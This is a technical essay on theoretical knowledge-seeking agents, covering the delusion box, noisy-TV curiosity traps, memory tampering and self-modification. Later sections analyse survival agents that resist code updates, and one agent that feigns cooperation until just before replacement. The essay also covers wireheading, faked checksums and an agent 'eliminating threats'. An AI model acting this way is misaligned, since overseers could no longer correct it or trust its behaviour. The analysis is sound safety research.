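There are two ways to measure how much an agent learns from a single percept. Aslanides's definition uses the drop in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, which measures how much more certain the agent has become. The other way is to use the divergence of the agent's new beliefs from its old ones, which measures how much those beliefs have changed.

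The two measures can even differ in sign. Suppose a percept moves the probabilities an agent assigns to two environments from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5. The entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so by the first measure the agent has lost 0.53 bits of certainty. The divergence of the new beliefs from the old is 0.74 bits, so by the second measure the agent has gained by discovering that it was overconfident.

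They are equal when averaged over all possible results. Suppose an experiment has a 20 percent chance of moving the agent's beliefs to 0.5 and 0.5, and an 80 percent chance of making it certain that the first environment is the true one. The expected drop in entropy is 0.2 × (−0.53) + 0.8 × 0.47 = 0.27 bits. The divergence is 0.74 bits after the first result and 0.15 bits after the second, so the expected divergence is 0.2 × 0.74 + 0.8 × 0.15, which is also 0.27 bits. This holds for every experiment, because the formula derived above for the expected drop in entropy also gives the expected divergence.

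An ideal planner uses only expectations, so it would choose the same actions with either utility. The difference matters for a system that learns from the utility it actually receives. If that utility were the drop in entropy, the system would be penalized each time it discovered that it had been too confident.

### How much there is to learn

If the agent measures information gain as a drop in entropy, its gains over a lifetime add up to the entropy of its prior minus the entropy of its final beliefs. Entropy cannot fall below zero, so the total cannot exceed the entropy of the prior. An agent with 256 equally likely hypotheses can gain at most 8 bits, no matter how long it lives. With the divergence measure, the total can be higher in a particular run, but its expected value has the same limit. A reward-seeking agent has no comparable limit, because it can receive the same reward repeatedly.

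AIXI's prior, however, has infinite entropy, because it gives each hypothesis at least a fixed fraction of the weight that any given computable prior would, and some computable priors have infinite entropy. One example gives the $n$th hypothesis a weight proportional to $1/(n\log^2 n)$, which shrinks too slowly for the entropy to be finite.

A drop in entropy then makes no sense as a measure, because it may mean subtracting infinity from infinity. The expected divergence still works, because it can never exceed the entropy of the next percept. With 256 possible percepts, it is at most 8 bits per step. An agent with a finite horizon, or with weights on future steps that shrink fast enough, can therefore compare its plans. An agent that weighted all future steps equally might expect infinite gain from several plans and have no basis for choosing between them.

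Each particular world still has a finite limit. If the true environment has a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$, the mixture always gives the agent's percepts at least $2^{-1000}$ times the probability that the true environment gives them. Over an unlimited future, the agent's total surprise can therefore exceed that of someone who knew the true environment by at most 1,000 bits. The average of this limit over all environments, weighted by the prior, is the prior's entropy, which is infinite because the agent considers environments of unlimited complexity.

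Even so, the agent may never become certain which environment it is in. Aslanides gives the example of a hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No observation before then can distinguish it from the hypothesis that emeralds stay green, and a similar hypothesis can always be made with a later date.

### What theorists have proved

Orseau proved that his 2011 agent is asymptotically optimal for a certain class of horizon functions. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) summarizes the result for both entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents: when the possible environments are all the deterministic computable ones, the value of the agent's behavior converges to the best possible value with probability 1. According to Aslanides, the result extends to random environments for the KL agent.

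Optimality here is relative to the agent's own utility function. In a deterministic world, maximizing entropy is equivalent to maximizing information, so an optimal Shannon agent is also an optimal learner. In a random world, a Shannon agent may do very well by its own utility function by watching random noise on a screen, without being an optimal learner.

Asymptotic optimality also compares the agent with the best that is still possible from its current position. Once an agent has fallen into a trap, every policy is equally good, so even a disastrous one counts as optimal from then on. Aslanides recommends taking asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt" for this reason. Orseau and his co-authors say that the KL agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, a claim discussed below. The convergence results also don't limit how long learning takes, so an agent could satisfy them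 and still learn very slowly.

Orseau and colleagues prove a stronger result for the KL agent. For any countable class of random environments and any prior over it, the agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. AIXI has no such guarantee.

The formula for expected information gain helps explain the difference. Suppose the true environment has a weight of 0.2 in the agent's beliefs and, for some plan the agent is not following, its predictions diverge from the mixture's by 0.5 bits. None of the formula's terms can be negative, so the plan has an expected gain of at least 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 bits. An agent that values information will not ignore such a plan unless it has a better one.

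Conversely, if the best available plan has an expected gain of only 0.01 bits, then no plan can have a divergence of more than 0.05 bits, so the agent must already predict the results of every plan quite well. As the agent learns, the best expected gain shrinks toward zero, while the weight of the true environment almost surely stays above some positive level. The agent's predictions about every plan therefore approach the truth. This guarantee covers only plans that fit within the agent's horizon and start from its current situation, so it excludes knowledge that the agent could have gained earlier but no longer can.

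This ability to explore also makes the KL agent useful as a component of reward-seeking agents such as Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which explores in bursts and is discussed below.

### What a computer could approximate

A knowledge-seeking agent with a universal prior is no easier to run than AIXI. Leike and Hutter ask whether a computer could at least approach its behavior. They call a quantity limit computable if some program can keep revising its answer so that it approaches the correct one.

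They prove that this is possible for agents with a finite horizon that are allowed to fall short of the best value by a small, fixed amount. The result covers both entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents. For exactly optimal agents, their method needs a more powerful machine that can also consult a halting oracle, a device that correctly determines whether any given program will ever stop. Exact optimality is harder because when two actions have almost the same value, an approximation may never settle which is better, whereas an agent that accepts a small loss can choose either. Leike and Hutter leave open whether exactly optimal agents need this much power, but expect that they do.

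They also found that missing probability in the prior can ruin an entropy-seeking agent. The probability is missing because some programs in the mixture stop producing percepts. Leike and Hutter give an example with two equally likely environments and two actions. Under the first action, each environment produces a percept with probability 0.1 and otherwise ends. The percept is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other, so it reveals which environment the agent is in. Under the second action, both environments produce a 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise end, so the percept reveals nothing.

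If the agent puts these probabilities into the entropy formula without correcting them, the informative action gets

$$-2\times0.05\log_2 0.05\approx0.432,$$

and the uninformative one gets $-0.5\log_2 0.5=0.5$. The agent chooses the action that cannot teach it anything. It has mistaken the chance that the environment will end for something worth learning.

The solution is to normalize the mixture by dividing the probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1. The informative action is then worth 1 bit and the uninformative one 0 bits. Leike and Hutter show that the normalized prior predicts at least as well as the original and remains limit computable. Another option is to remove every program that produces only a finite output, but they prove that for some universal machines the resulting prior is not even limit computable.

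Normalization is a problem if the missing probability represents a real chance of death. In the example, the corrected agent chooses an action after which the environment ends nine times out of ten, and it ignores that risk. The correction makes the agent value the right kind of percept, but it does so by assuming a percept will always arrive.

### Small experiments in a maze

Aslanides and colleagues ran simplified versions of the three agents in mazes of 10 by 10 tiles. A single dispenser gave a reward with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spent on it. The agents planned 6 steps ahead by simulating 600 possible futures before each move. The main measure was the share of reachable tiles an agent had visited.

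One experiment tested the attraction to noise directly. A tile next to the starting position produced random percepts from a large set. The Square and Shannon agents stayed with the noise and stopped exploring, while the KL agent explored the maze normally. The maze was designed to trap the first two agents, so the result confirms the theory but does not indicate how often such traps would occur elsewhere.

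The other experiments used the ordinary maze and two kinds of prior knowledge. In the "location" model, the agent knew the layout of the maze and was uncertain only about where the dispenser was. In the "tile" model, it had separate beliefs about each tile and did not know the layout. Aslanides gives the averages after 200 steps over 50 runs, with standard deviations:

| Agent | Tiles visited, location model | Tiles visited, tile model |
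|---|---|---|
| KL | 77.2% ± 20.6 | 98.8% ± 0.9 |
| Square | 66.2% ± 27.4 | 86.9% ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9% ± 29.6 | 72.7% ± 10.0 |

The KL agent did best with both models, but its lead with the location model is weak evidence that its goal is better. Once an agent found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn. The dispenser was then the only source of randomness, so the Square and Shannon agents stayed there. The KL agent now valued all actions equally, so it moved at random and sometimes reached new tiles. Its lead of 11 percentage points is also only a little over twice the standard error.

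The result is clearer with the tile model, where finding the dispenser gave the agent no information about the other tiles. The KL agent continued to explore deliberately and had visited more than 90 percent of the maze after 100 steps. The comparison between Square and Shannon is less reliable. The planning method requires a known range of possible utilities, but the Shannon agent's utility has no upper limit, so the programmers had to choose a limit arbitrarily. Aslanides thinks this explains why the Shannon agent did worse.

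The results also show that the behavior of these agents can depend heavily on the hypotheses they are given, which someone still has to choose even though nobody has to supply rewards. Aslanides says that knowledge is an objective quantity "up to a choice of model class and prior". The same KL agent explored 77 percent of the same maze with one model and 99 percent with the other.

With the location model, the Square and Shannon agents collected more reward than the reward-seeking agent, although they placed no value on reward. They had a reason to stay at the dispenser, the only source of randomness, but a reward-seeking agent with the same beliefs should have done at least as well on average. Aslanides gave the reward-seeking agent more than three times as many simulated futures and got a similar result. He also considered a programming error but thought it unlikely. The cause is still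 unknown, so the smaller differences between these agents may be due to the approximate planner rather than their goals.

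## Whether knowledge can be faked

Orseau thinks a knowledge-seeking agent resists the delusion box. Rewards are easy to fake, he said in the interview with Muehlhauser, but "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". An agent that writes its own percepts already knows what it is going to write, so reading them teaches it nothing.

The argument assumes that the agent knows what the box will output, that a fully expected percept has no value, that there is still something to learn about the world behind the box, and that the agent cannot tamper with the beliefs that determine what counts as new. If all four assumptions hold, the agent has no lasting reason to use the box. The utility functions guarantee that a fully expected percept adds nothing, and in a complex world there is something to learn for a long time. The assumptions about the box's output and the agent's beliefs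 are less secure.

### What Statement 4 establishes

Ring and Orseau argue in Statement 4 that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use the delusion box". Their argument reverses the one for the prediction-seeking agent. Suppose the agent programs the box to output an endless string of zeros. Every environment that contains a box then produces the same percepts, so the agent can never rule any of them out. In the earlier example, these environments had a combined weight of $2^{-20}$ and the true environment a weight of $2^{-1000}$. While the agent uses the box, it cannot make its history less probable than $2^{-20}$. It can get closer to $2^{-1000}$ by observing the real world, so it prefers to do that.

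How strongly the agent prefers this depends on its utility function. For the Shannon agent, the choice is between 20 bits and up to 1,000. For the Square agent, which Ring and Orseau use, the difference is less than one millionth. A perfect maximizer would still choose the better option, but an approximate planner could easily miss it.

The statement covers only an "optimal" agent, which plans with full knowledge of the true environment but measures its utility with the prior of an agent that lacks this knowledge. Ring and Orseau "expect" the learning agent to behave similarly. Orseau's convergence theorem supports this expectation, but only in the long run, in deterministic worlds and for certain horizons. Ring and Orseau write at one point that the knowledge-seeking agent "succumbs least easily" to the box, but at another that it will not deceive itself at all.

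A more direct argument applies to a learning agent that already knows how the box works. Such an agent has unlimited computing power, so it could run the box's program on the raw percept itself. It can therefore learn everything from the raw percept that it would learn from the processed one. If the inner environment sends one of four equally likely percepts, the agent can learn 2 bits from it. A program that rearranges the four still leaves 2 bits, one that merges them into two pairs leaves 1 bit, and one that outputs a constant leaves none. No deterministic program leaves more than 2. Rewards differ because a program can turn a low reward into a high one.

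An agent that is still unsure about the box has a reason to use it, since every program it sends tests the box. It may also come back later to check that the box still works the same way. So it is accurate to say that the agent will not use the box consistently, but "never" would be too strong.

Orseau also warns against confusing knowledge with successful prediction. If the goal were to predict all possible futures, an agent could achieve it by jumping into a trap where every action has the same result. He says the knowledge-seeking agent assigns no value to such a jump.

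### When the agent does not know what it will write

Ring and Orseau's box applies a fixed function to the inner environment's output, but a real device might also contain a random number generator. The agent would then know which program it had sent but not what it would see next. The Shannon agent might set up this random output itself and watch it forever, as it would watch the random screen described earlier.

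The KL agent would lose interest once it had learned how probable each symbol was, because it doesn't need to predict the symbols themselves. As with the screen, this happens only if one of its hypotheses treats the symbols as random.

Limited computing power creates a different problem, which does not arise for Ring and Orseau's agents because they are not computable. Suppose a real machine programs the box to display the digits of π, starting from the trillionth. The machine knows the program but not its output, so each digit can surprise it by about 3.3 bits, and the digits never end. An ideal agent would learn nothing, because it would know every digit in advance.

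The definitions imply that a limited version of the Shannon agent would be attracted to this display. A limited version of the KL agent would respond according to how its designers represented its uncertainty. It would ignore the digits if it treated them as random noise, but if it treated each possible digit as a separate hypothesis about its environment, it would count 3.3 bits of information gain for each one shown. It would be learning true facts of arithmetic, so it would not exactly be deceiving itself. But it would be doing this instead of studying its surroundings, and it could continue for as long as it had the computing power.

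### Curious neural networks and the noisy television

Engineers met a version of this problem in practice. They often give a learning system an extra reward for curiosity, so that it explores even when the task rarely provides one. The simplest method rewards the system for its own prediction errors. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the method and its weakness to Schmidhuber's work in 1991. The system can never learn to predict noise, so its errors stay high and it keeps seeking the noise. Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward the system for reducing its errors over time.

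The best-known demonstration is *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, in which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on 54 games and simulations with curiosity as the only reward. They defined the reward as the surprise of the latest observation, which is what the Shannon agent values, but in practice they approximated it with a squared prediction error. The results were often impressive. One agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros.

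Burda and colleagues had not seen agents get stuck on noise in these games, so they built a test. In a maze of nine rooms, an agent started in the room furthest from a goal worth a single reward. Agents without curiosity never found the goal, while those with curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched the television to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

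Burda and colleagues conclude that an agent that is itself the source of randomness "can reward itself without making any actual progress". They add that the same happens without true randomness when a poor learning algorithm or too simple a model makes predictable events look unpredictable. The digits of π would be an extreme case.

One early defense is to measure a curious agent's prediction errors only on features of the scene that the agent can affect, which lets it ignore a television that changes by itself. This defense fails if the agent has a remote control, because it can then affect the picture by changing the channel. Burda and colleagues tested a system with this defense, and the television slowed it too.

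*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) still called robust exploration near such noise an open problem. Its method returns to rewarding progress. One network predicts the next observation, and another estimates what the first one's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the reduction in error. Noise is as unpredictable after an update as before it, so on average it should earn no reward.

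Their test in a simple driving task, MountainCar, closely resembles a delusion box. One action froze the true state of the world and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. Adding this action reduced the share of possible states explored by a system that attends only to what it can affect from 91 to 13 percent. The progress-based method fell only from 77 to 67 percent. The second-best method with the action available, which rewards disagreement among several models, reached 61 percent. The six-point gap between these two methods is small, given a standard deviation of about 15 points over five runs, but the fall from 91 to 13 percent is far too large to be chance.

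Hou and colleagues also used a 3D maze in which standing idle replaced the view with a random photograph. Their method visited about 1,340 of 2,176 possible states, the most of any method tested. In the same maze without noise, another method did slightly better. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports that a different curiosity method covered an entire 256-by-256 grid despite a noisy region. The noise was tied to that region, so the experiment did not test an agent with a remote control.

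These methods are stand-ins for information gain, which Hou and colleagues consider too computationally demanding to estimate directly in complex visual worlds. They prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that their reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, and otherwise at least proportional to it. The proof sets no upper limit on the reward, so a large reward could still accompany a small gain. An agent that optimizes a stand-in may therefore find ways to fake it even if it could not fake information gain itself.

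### Forgetting in order to learn again

So far the agent could change its percepts but not its beliefs. A real machine stores its beliefs in memory and might find a way to edit them. If it erased what it had learned, it could gain information by learning the same things again.

Suppose an agent has tested whether it is in environment A or B, and is now 99 percent sure that it is in A. It erases its records, returns to 50 percent, repeats the tests and becomes 99 percent sure again. If the agent measures information gain as the divergence of its new beliefs from its old ones, it gains 0.92 bits each time it relearns, and it can repeat the cycle forever. If it uses the drop in entropy, relearning gains the same amount, but erasing loses that amount, so the cycle gains nothing as long as the agent counts the loss. The two measures have the same expected value for ordinary percepts, but they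 differ here because the agent has changed its beliefs without any evidence.

Whether a planner would choose this cycle depends on how it evaluates its own future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes three types of agents that can rewrite their utility function or their way of choosing actions. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that time. An "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function but does not foresee that a modification will change its later behavior. A "realistic" agent also uses its current utility function but does foresee this change.

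In their example, a chess program discovers that a bug in its text interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. They prove that this is an optimal move for the hedonistic agent, which then has no reason to play well. The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it may change itself by accident. The realistic agent expects that its future self would stop trying to win, so it rejects the change. Any modification it does make leaves its behavior as good as before, judged by its original utility function.

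Everitt and colleagues name knowledge-seeking as one of the utility functions their framework allows. A realistic knowledge-seeking agent would therefore not replace its goal of gaining knowledge with one that is easier to satisfy. But their theorem assumes that self-modification leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged, so it doesn't cover an agent that erases its beliefs. They point out that it doesn't cover tampering with percepts either.

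Their distinction can still be extended to beliefs, though this goes beyond what they prove. An agent that is 99 percent sure of A has 0.08 bits left to learn about the question. If it uses its present beliefs to evaluate the repeated tests, it expects to gain no more than that, and it could gain as much without erasing anything. If it instead counts whatever its future self will experience as learning, it expects to gain 0.92 bits per cycle and has a reason to forget.

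The knowledge-seeking agents defined earlier are safe by design because their utility depends on the complete history, which includes the original tests. Curious neural networks lack this protection because their reward depends on the network's current errors, so a network that forgot something could earn the reward for learning it again. Everitt and colleagues warn that systems built to optimize utility at each time step, as in reinforcement learning, have an incentive to modify themselves.

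### Memories that the environment can change

An agent may also lose its memory without choosing to. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring consider an environment that can rewrite the agent's record of its history. The agent's one way to check the record is to work out what it would have done at each past step. If the recorded actions differ, the record must be false.

This check is easy to evade. The environment can let the record grow by ten steps, delete the last five, change the final remaining observation and continue. The recorded actions are still the ones the agent would have chosen, so the agent doesn't notice the tampering. After 1,000 steps, it remembers about 500. The trick works on any agent, including a knowledge-seeking one, which might learn the same things repeatedly and count them as new each time.

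A trustworthy clock helps the knowledge-seeking agent by making deletions visible. The environment must then replace memories with false ones of the same length, and to make these convincing it must predict what the agent would have done. Orseau and Ring argue that reward-seeking and prediction-seeking agents can settle into predictable behavior, so an environment can deceive them infinitely often, but that it can deceive a knowledge-seeking agent only finitely often.

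Orseau and Ring argue by contradiction. Suppose the environment could always predict the knowledge-seeking agent's next action. Then one could describe a second environment that responds the same way to the predicted action but differently to some other action. The agent would never take the action that tells the two apart, which would contradict Orseau's proof that it eventually learns. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that an environment might still be able to build a convincing false history by systematically altering the real one, without predicting anything. Also, Orseau's convergence proof is for an agent whose memory is safe.

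Memory loss can trap an agent in a loop. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that keeps resetting the agent's memory to the same state and gives a reward only if the agent departs from its earlier choice. A deterministic agent always makes the same choice from the same memory, so it never gets the reward, while an agent that chooses between two actions by flipping a coin gets it half the time. A deterministic knowledge-seeker in a similar situation would repeat the same experiment forever because it would not remember having done it before.

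None of this gives the agent a reason to seek amnesia, but if it believes its memory is safe, it has no reason to avoid amnesia either. Orseau and Ring (2012) warn in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* that an agent may take serious risks if it does not recognize that something could alter its memory or computer.

### Is knowledge the only goal that cannot be faked?

Orseau told Muehlhauser that he was "not 100% sure", but that knowledge-seeking might be the only "non-trivial" utility function that is impossible to fake. The word "non-trivial" is necessary because a goal that nobody would build an agent to pursue, such as always pressing the same button, is also impossible to fake if its utility depends only on the agent's actions.

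Hibbard's model-based utility functions are the main challenge to this remark. Hibbard's agent first infers a model of the world from its history, and then calculates utility from what the model implies about the world's hidden state. If $q_0$ is the most probable model given the history $h$, and $z$ is a possible sequence of the model's internal states, the utility is

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z).$$

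The agent considers every way the hidden state might have developed and weights the utility of each by its probability. It values a percept only as evidence about the state.

In one of his examples, an agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next position of a switch, which stays in place for four steps and then takes a random position. If the agent watches the switch, it knows three of every four positions and guesses the other, so it averages 0.875. The agent also has a delusion box that lets it set its own observations. It leaves the box off, because with the box on it would lose track of the switch and average 0.5. Making its observations match its predictions would not help, because the utility depends on where the agent's model places the real switch.

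This agent does not value knowledge for its own sake, yet the box cannot satisfy it. Orseau's remark is therefore too strong if it covers all utility functions, although knowledge and utility are closely linked in this example. Hibbard explains more generally that such agents need accurate estimates of the world's state and must keep observing to get them. He notes that in a deterministic world, however, an agent with an accurate model can calculate the state without looking, so its utility function gives it no reason to keep its observations accurate.

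This remedy requires someone to specify which features of the world matter before the agent has learned what the world contains. In Hibbard's example, utility is 1 when "John Smith" is healthy, so the agent must find things in its learned model that correspond to John Smith and to his health. It may find nothing, or several candidates. Hibbard accepts that the method cannot work in arbitrary environments, but expects it to work in the physical world, where designers know roughly what to describe. He gives two small examples, but no general proof, to support the claim that such agents avoid the box.

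The model must also be accurate. In his 2013 note, Hibbard replies that an agent with an inaccurate model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, if it mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, it may shoot itself while drying its hair. This is true, but it does not make an accurate model any easier to learn. His design uses a separate training utility function until the model is good enough, then switches to the intended one.

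That switch conflicts with what Everitt and colleagues found about realistic agents. If the training function rewarded knowledge, for example, an agent that could modify itself would judge the coming switch by its effect on knowledge and try to prevent it. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar problem for agents whose utility function changes as they learn what to value. A realistic agent would also resist designers who tried to correct a mistake in its goal.

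A knowledge-seeking agent doesn't need a description of what matters or a switch, because its utility function applies to any environment it can represent. A narrower version of Orseau's remark is therefore still plausible, that knowledge is the only useful goal that an agent cannot fake and that its designers can define without describing the world. Hibbard objects that this goal is too specialized. People want agents for many different tasks, and an agent that values only knowledge will do a task only when it can learn something from it.

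## Making survival the goal

The agents compared so far can use the delusion box without risk, because nothing in their environment can damage them. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau remove this protection by letting the environment rewrite the agent's code. They also define a survival agent, which values only keeping its code unchanged.

Ring and Orseau use the survival agent as a point of comparison, to find out which of the other agents start to behave like it once their code is at risk. They consider such behavior undesirable and recommend the knowledge-seeking agent instead.

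### Code that the environment can change

In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), Orseau and Ring let the agent rewrite its own code, but the environment could only read that code. In the delusion box paper from the same year, the environment can also write to it. The program is now part of the inner environment, among the things the agent acts on, but an infinitely fast computer outside that environment still runs it. A later survey, *Embedded Agency* (2019), treats the whole agent as "just another physical system, made of parts that can be modified".

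Each action now has three parts: a program for the delusion box, an ordinary action in the inner environment, and the code that the agent proposes to run next. The environment returns an ordinary observation $o''$ and the code $c$ that will actually run next, which may or may not be what the agent proposed. The value of an action becomes

$$v_t(h,a)=\sum_{o=\langle o'',c\rangle}\rho(o\mid ha)\,\big[\,w(t,|h'|)\,u(h')+v_t(h',c(h'))\,\big],\qquad h'=hao.$$

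In the earlier equations, the agent assumed that it would take the best action at every later step. Here its next action is $c(h')$, the new code's output after the history $h'$. If the new code would choose badly, the agent expects this and gives the change a low value. It also judges the new code's choices by its present utility function $u$. According to Everitt and colleagues, the ability to modify oneself is harmless under these two conditions.

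An agent dies, in this sense, when its code changes so that it no longer optimizes its original utility function, even if the machine keeps running and producing actions. Death can be temporary, because the environment may restore the original code.

### The survival agent

The survival agent's utility at step $t$ is

$$u_t=1\ \text{ if }\ c_t=c_0,\qquad u_t=0\ \text{ otherwise,}$$

where $c_0$ is the code it started with. It counts every step within its horizon equally, as the reward-seeking agent does. It therefore maximizes the expected number of those steps at which its code is intact.

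Such an agent has some reason to learn about its environment. Suppose it faces a 1 percent risk of permanent deletion at every step. If it looks 100 steps ahead, it expects to survive about 63 of them. But suppose that exploring for ten steps, at a risk of 3 percent each, would teach it how to cut the risk to 0.1 percent for the remaining steps. It would then expect to survive about 72 steps, so it explores. An agent that looks only 20 steps ahead expects to survive about 18 steps without exploring and 16 with it, so it doesn't explore.

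The survival agent gains little from the delusion box. In Ring and Orseau's model, the box changes only the ordinary observation, and the agent receives its current code directly from the environment. So it cannot use the box to make itself appear intact, and if it distorted its observations it would miss signs of danger. Ring and Orseau call this intuitively clear but do not prove it. They also mention that some environments might alter the agent's code if it leaves the box off, in which case the optimal survival agent would use the box.

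The agent's resistance to the box depends on that direct report. A real machine would have to check its code by some measurement, such as computing a checksum (a short number derived from a file) and comparing it with a stored value. If its utility depended on the result, it could tamper with the check, like a chess program that can fake its victory screen.

### How caution ends exploration

Ring and Orseau argue in Statement 5 that the survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. Their example has two actions. Action 1 leaves the agent alone, while action 0 deletes its code for one step and restores it at the next. The agent loses one unit of utility each time it tries action 0, so once it is confident enough of this pattern, it never chooses action 0 again. If the environment later changed and action 0 became useful, the agent would not find out. Orseau had used the same method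 to prove that AIXI can stop exploring too early.

The agent can get stuck repeating one action. Suppose it expects to survive 95 of the next 100 steps by repeating action 1, and assigns probability $p$ to action 0 now opening a shelter, where it would survive all 100. It would gain five steps if action 0 worked and lose about one if it failed, so trying is worthwhile only if $5p>1-p$, or $p>1/6$. Each failure lowers $p$. Once $p$ falls below 1/6, the agent stays with action 1, even if the shelter exists and will later be its only protection. An agent that already expected to survive all 100 steps would not try action 0 at any value of $p$.

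### Which agents come to resemble it

According to Statement 6, a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box is equivalent to the survival agent. The proof needs several special conditions. The agent already knows the true environment, and its code can change into only one other program, the "simpleton", which always takes the same action and makes the box output 0. The agent can also overwrite its reward without losing information, because the rest of the percept contains a copy of the true reward.

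While its code is intact, this agent programs the box to give it a reward of 1 at every step, since anything less would not be optimal. If it becomes the simpleton, it gets 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, and an agent that maximizes one maximizes the other. (Strictly, the reward in the proof depends on the code one step earlier than in the survival agent's definition, which matters only at the edge of the horizon.)

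Much depends on the condition about the simpleton. If someone could replace the agent with a two-line program that kept the box's output at 1 forever, the reward-seeking agent would lose nothing and have no reason to resist, whereas the survival agent would lose everything. Ring and Orseau think their argument applies more generally, and expect real reward-seeking agents to behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". This is plausible if most changes to the code would interrupt the reward. But such an agent protects its code only as far as its supply of reward depends on that code.

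The goal-seeking agent faces a conflict, because the box replaces its real observations with fake success, and it may need those observations to stay alive. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first look for a safe state and then use the box for as long as it needs. It could reach safety by hiding, negotiating or "eliminating threats", which might include people. Alternatively, it might pursue its real goal, unless that were too dangerous.

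For the prediction-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau consider a different simpleton that lets every observation through unchanged. In a complex world this would lead to many wrong predictions, so the agent has a reason to keep its code. But it can avoid mistakes only by blinding itself, and it needs information to avoid danger. Ring and Orseau call this a "cruel dilemma" and think the agent may well choose the box.

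Statement 7 is that the knowledge-seeking agent does not reduce to a survival agent. Ring and Orseau argue this for a simpler relative that gets a utility of 1 whenever its input differs from its prediction. They assume that a modified agent receives only predictable zeros. Being surprised then requires intact code, but intact code does not guarantee surprise, so the two utility functions differ. (The paper prints the two implications the wrong way round, though the reasoning is clear.)

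Given a choice between a vault and an expedition, a survival agent chooses the vault and a knowledge-seeking agent chooses the expedition. In the vault, the agent would be safe for 100 steps but see nothing new. The expedition would provide 10 bits of information and then have a 50% chance of destroying the agent.

The knowledge-seeking agent still protects itself when it can, because it needs intact code to keep choosing informative actions. Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make it somewhat more timid. It has a reason to survive only while there is something to learn, so a KL agent with nothing left to learn would be indifferent to deletion, whereas the survival agent always has a reason to prevent it.

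### The Simpleton Gambit

In their companion paper, Orseau and Ring use a thought experiment, the Simpleton Gambit, to ask whether agents would modify themselves to their own detriment. The agent is offered a very large gain in exchange for replacing its code with a program that can only repeat a default action. The definitions imply the following answers for agents that have no delusion box and are sure the offer is honest.

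| Agent | What would count as a great gain | Does it accept? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | More reward than it could earn by acting | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching its goal sooner | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | An endless series of predictable percepts | Yes, if it would otherwise make mistakes |
| Knowledge-seeking | More information than it could find by acting | Yes, if its utility still counts percepts that arrive after the change |
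| Survival | Nothing, because the new code is not the original | No |

The agents that accept the gambit are not making a mistake by their own standards. They value their abilities as a means, and the gambit offers them the end directly. The strangest case is the knowledge-seeking agent, which accepts because its utility depends on the history, and the history can go on ruling out environments even if no program remains that could use the knowledge. It would refuse if its designers required its own code to do the learning.

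False offers are a more practical danger. Suppose a reward-seeking agent receives a reward of 0.6 per step, and someone offers it 1 per step to become a simpleton. If a false offer would leave it with nothing, the agent accepts once it is more than 60 percent sure the offer is genuine. If the offer turns out to be false, the agent can no longer do anything about it. An agent with access to a delusion box would have no reason to accept, since it could already give itself 1 per step.

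### What counts as the same agent

The survival agent refuses the gambit because it compares its current code with the original, character by character. This test is exact, but it gives odd results in ordinary cases.

A copy on another machine adds no utility, since the agent counts only the code that the environment returns to it as $c_t$, but the copy is useful as a backup. An agent that disappears for ten steps and then returns loses ten units of utility, whereas without a backup it would lose all the remaining ones. Any upgrade counts as death, even a one-character bug fix that makes the program far more likely to last, so the agent cannot improve its own code to survive better.

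The agent could lose its entire memory and still count as surviving, because its history is an input to its code, not part of it. This distinction is hard to apply to a neural network, which stores what it has learned in numerical weights. If the weights count as code, every training update would count as death, but if they don't, the network would survive even if someone replaced everything it had learned.

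Orseau and Ring point out that an agent whose code is part of its environment can predict that people will update it, perhaps to add sensors or make it more efficient. For the survival agent, this is a prediction of its own death. Suppose people plan to replace its code in 40 steps. Any attempt to stop them has a 10 percent chance of succeeding permanently, and otherwise leads to immediate deletion. An agent that looks 100 steps ahead expects to survive 10 steps if it resists now, 40 if it never resists, and 46 if it cooperates for 40 steps and then resists. It will therefore cooperate until the last moment, so its good behavior up to then is no evidence that it will accept the update.

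How the agent responds to a shutdown depends on how its designers define survival. The formal model leaves this choice out because it assumes that some code runs at every step. If the designers tested for survival by comparing files on a disk, a switched-off machine with an unchanged file would count as surviving. The agent might then accept a shutdown but resist a one-character correction to its code. If only running code counted as surviving, the agent would resist both.

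Orseau and Ring later described a survival agent with a looser test for survival. It lives in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple local rules. Its utility is 1 as long as one critical pattern, its "heart", stays intact. The rest of the agent can change, and it may even drift away from the cells where it started. To survive, it may have to learn to avoid "gliders", patterns that move across the grid and could destroy the heart.

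This agent could accept many upgrades, but someone must decide what its heart includes. If the heart includes the agent's goal, people still cannot correct a mistake in that goal. If it includes very little, the agent may keep its heart and lose everything its designers wanted to preserve. Orseau and Ring leave open what defines an agent's identity, where its boundary lies, and what it means for an agent to live or die.

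### Death as missing probability

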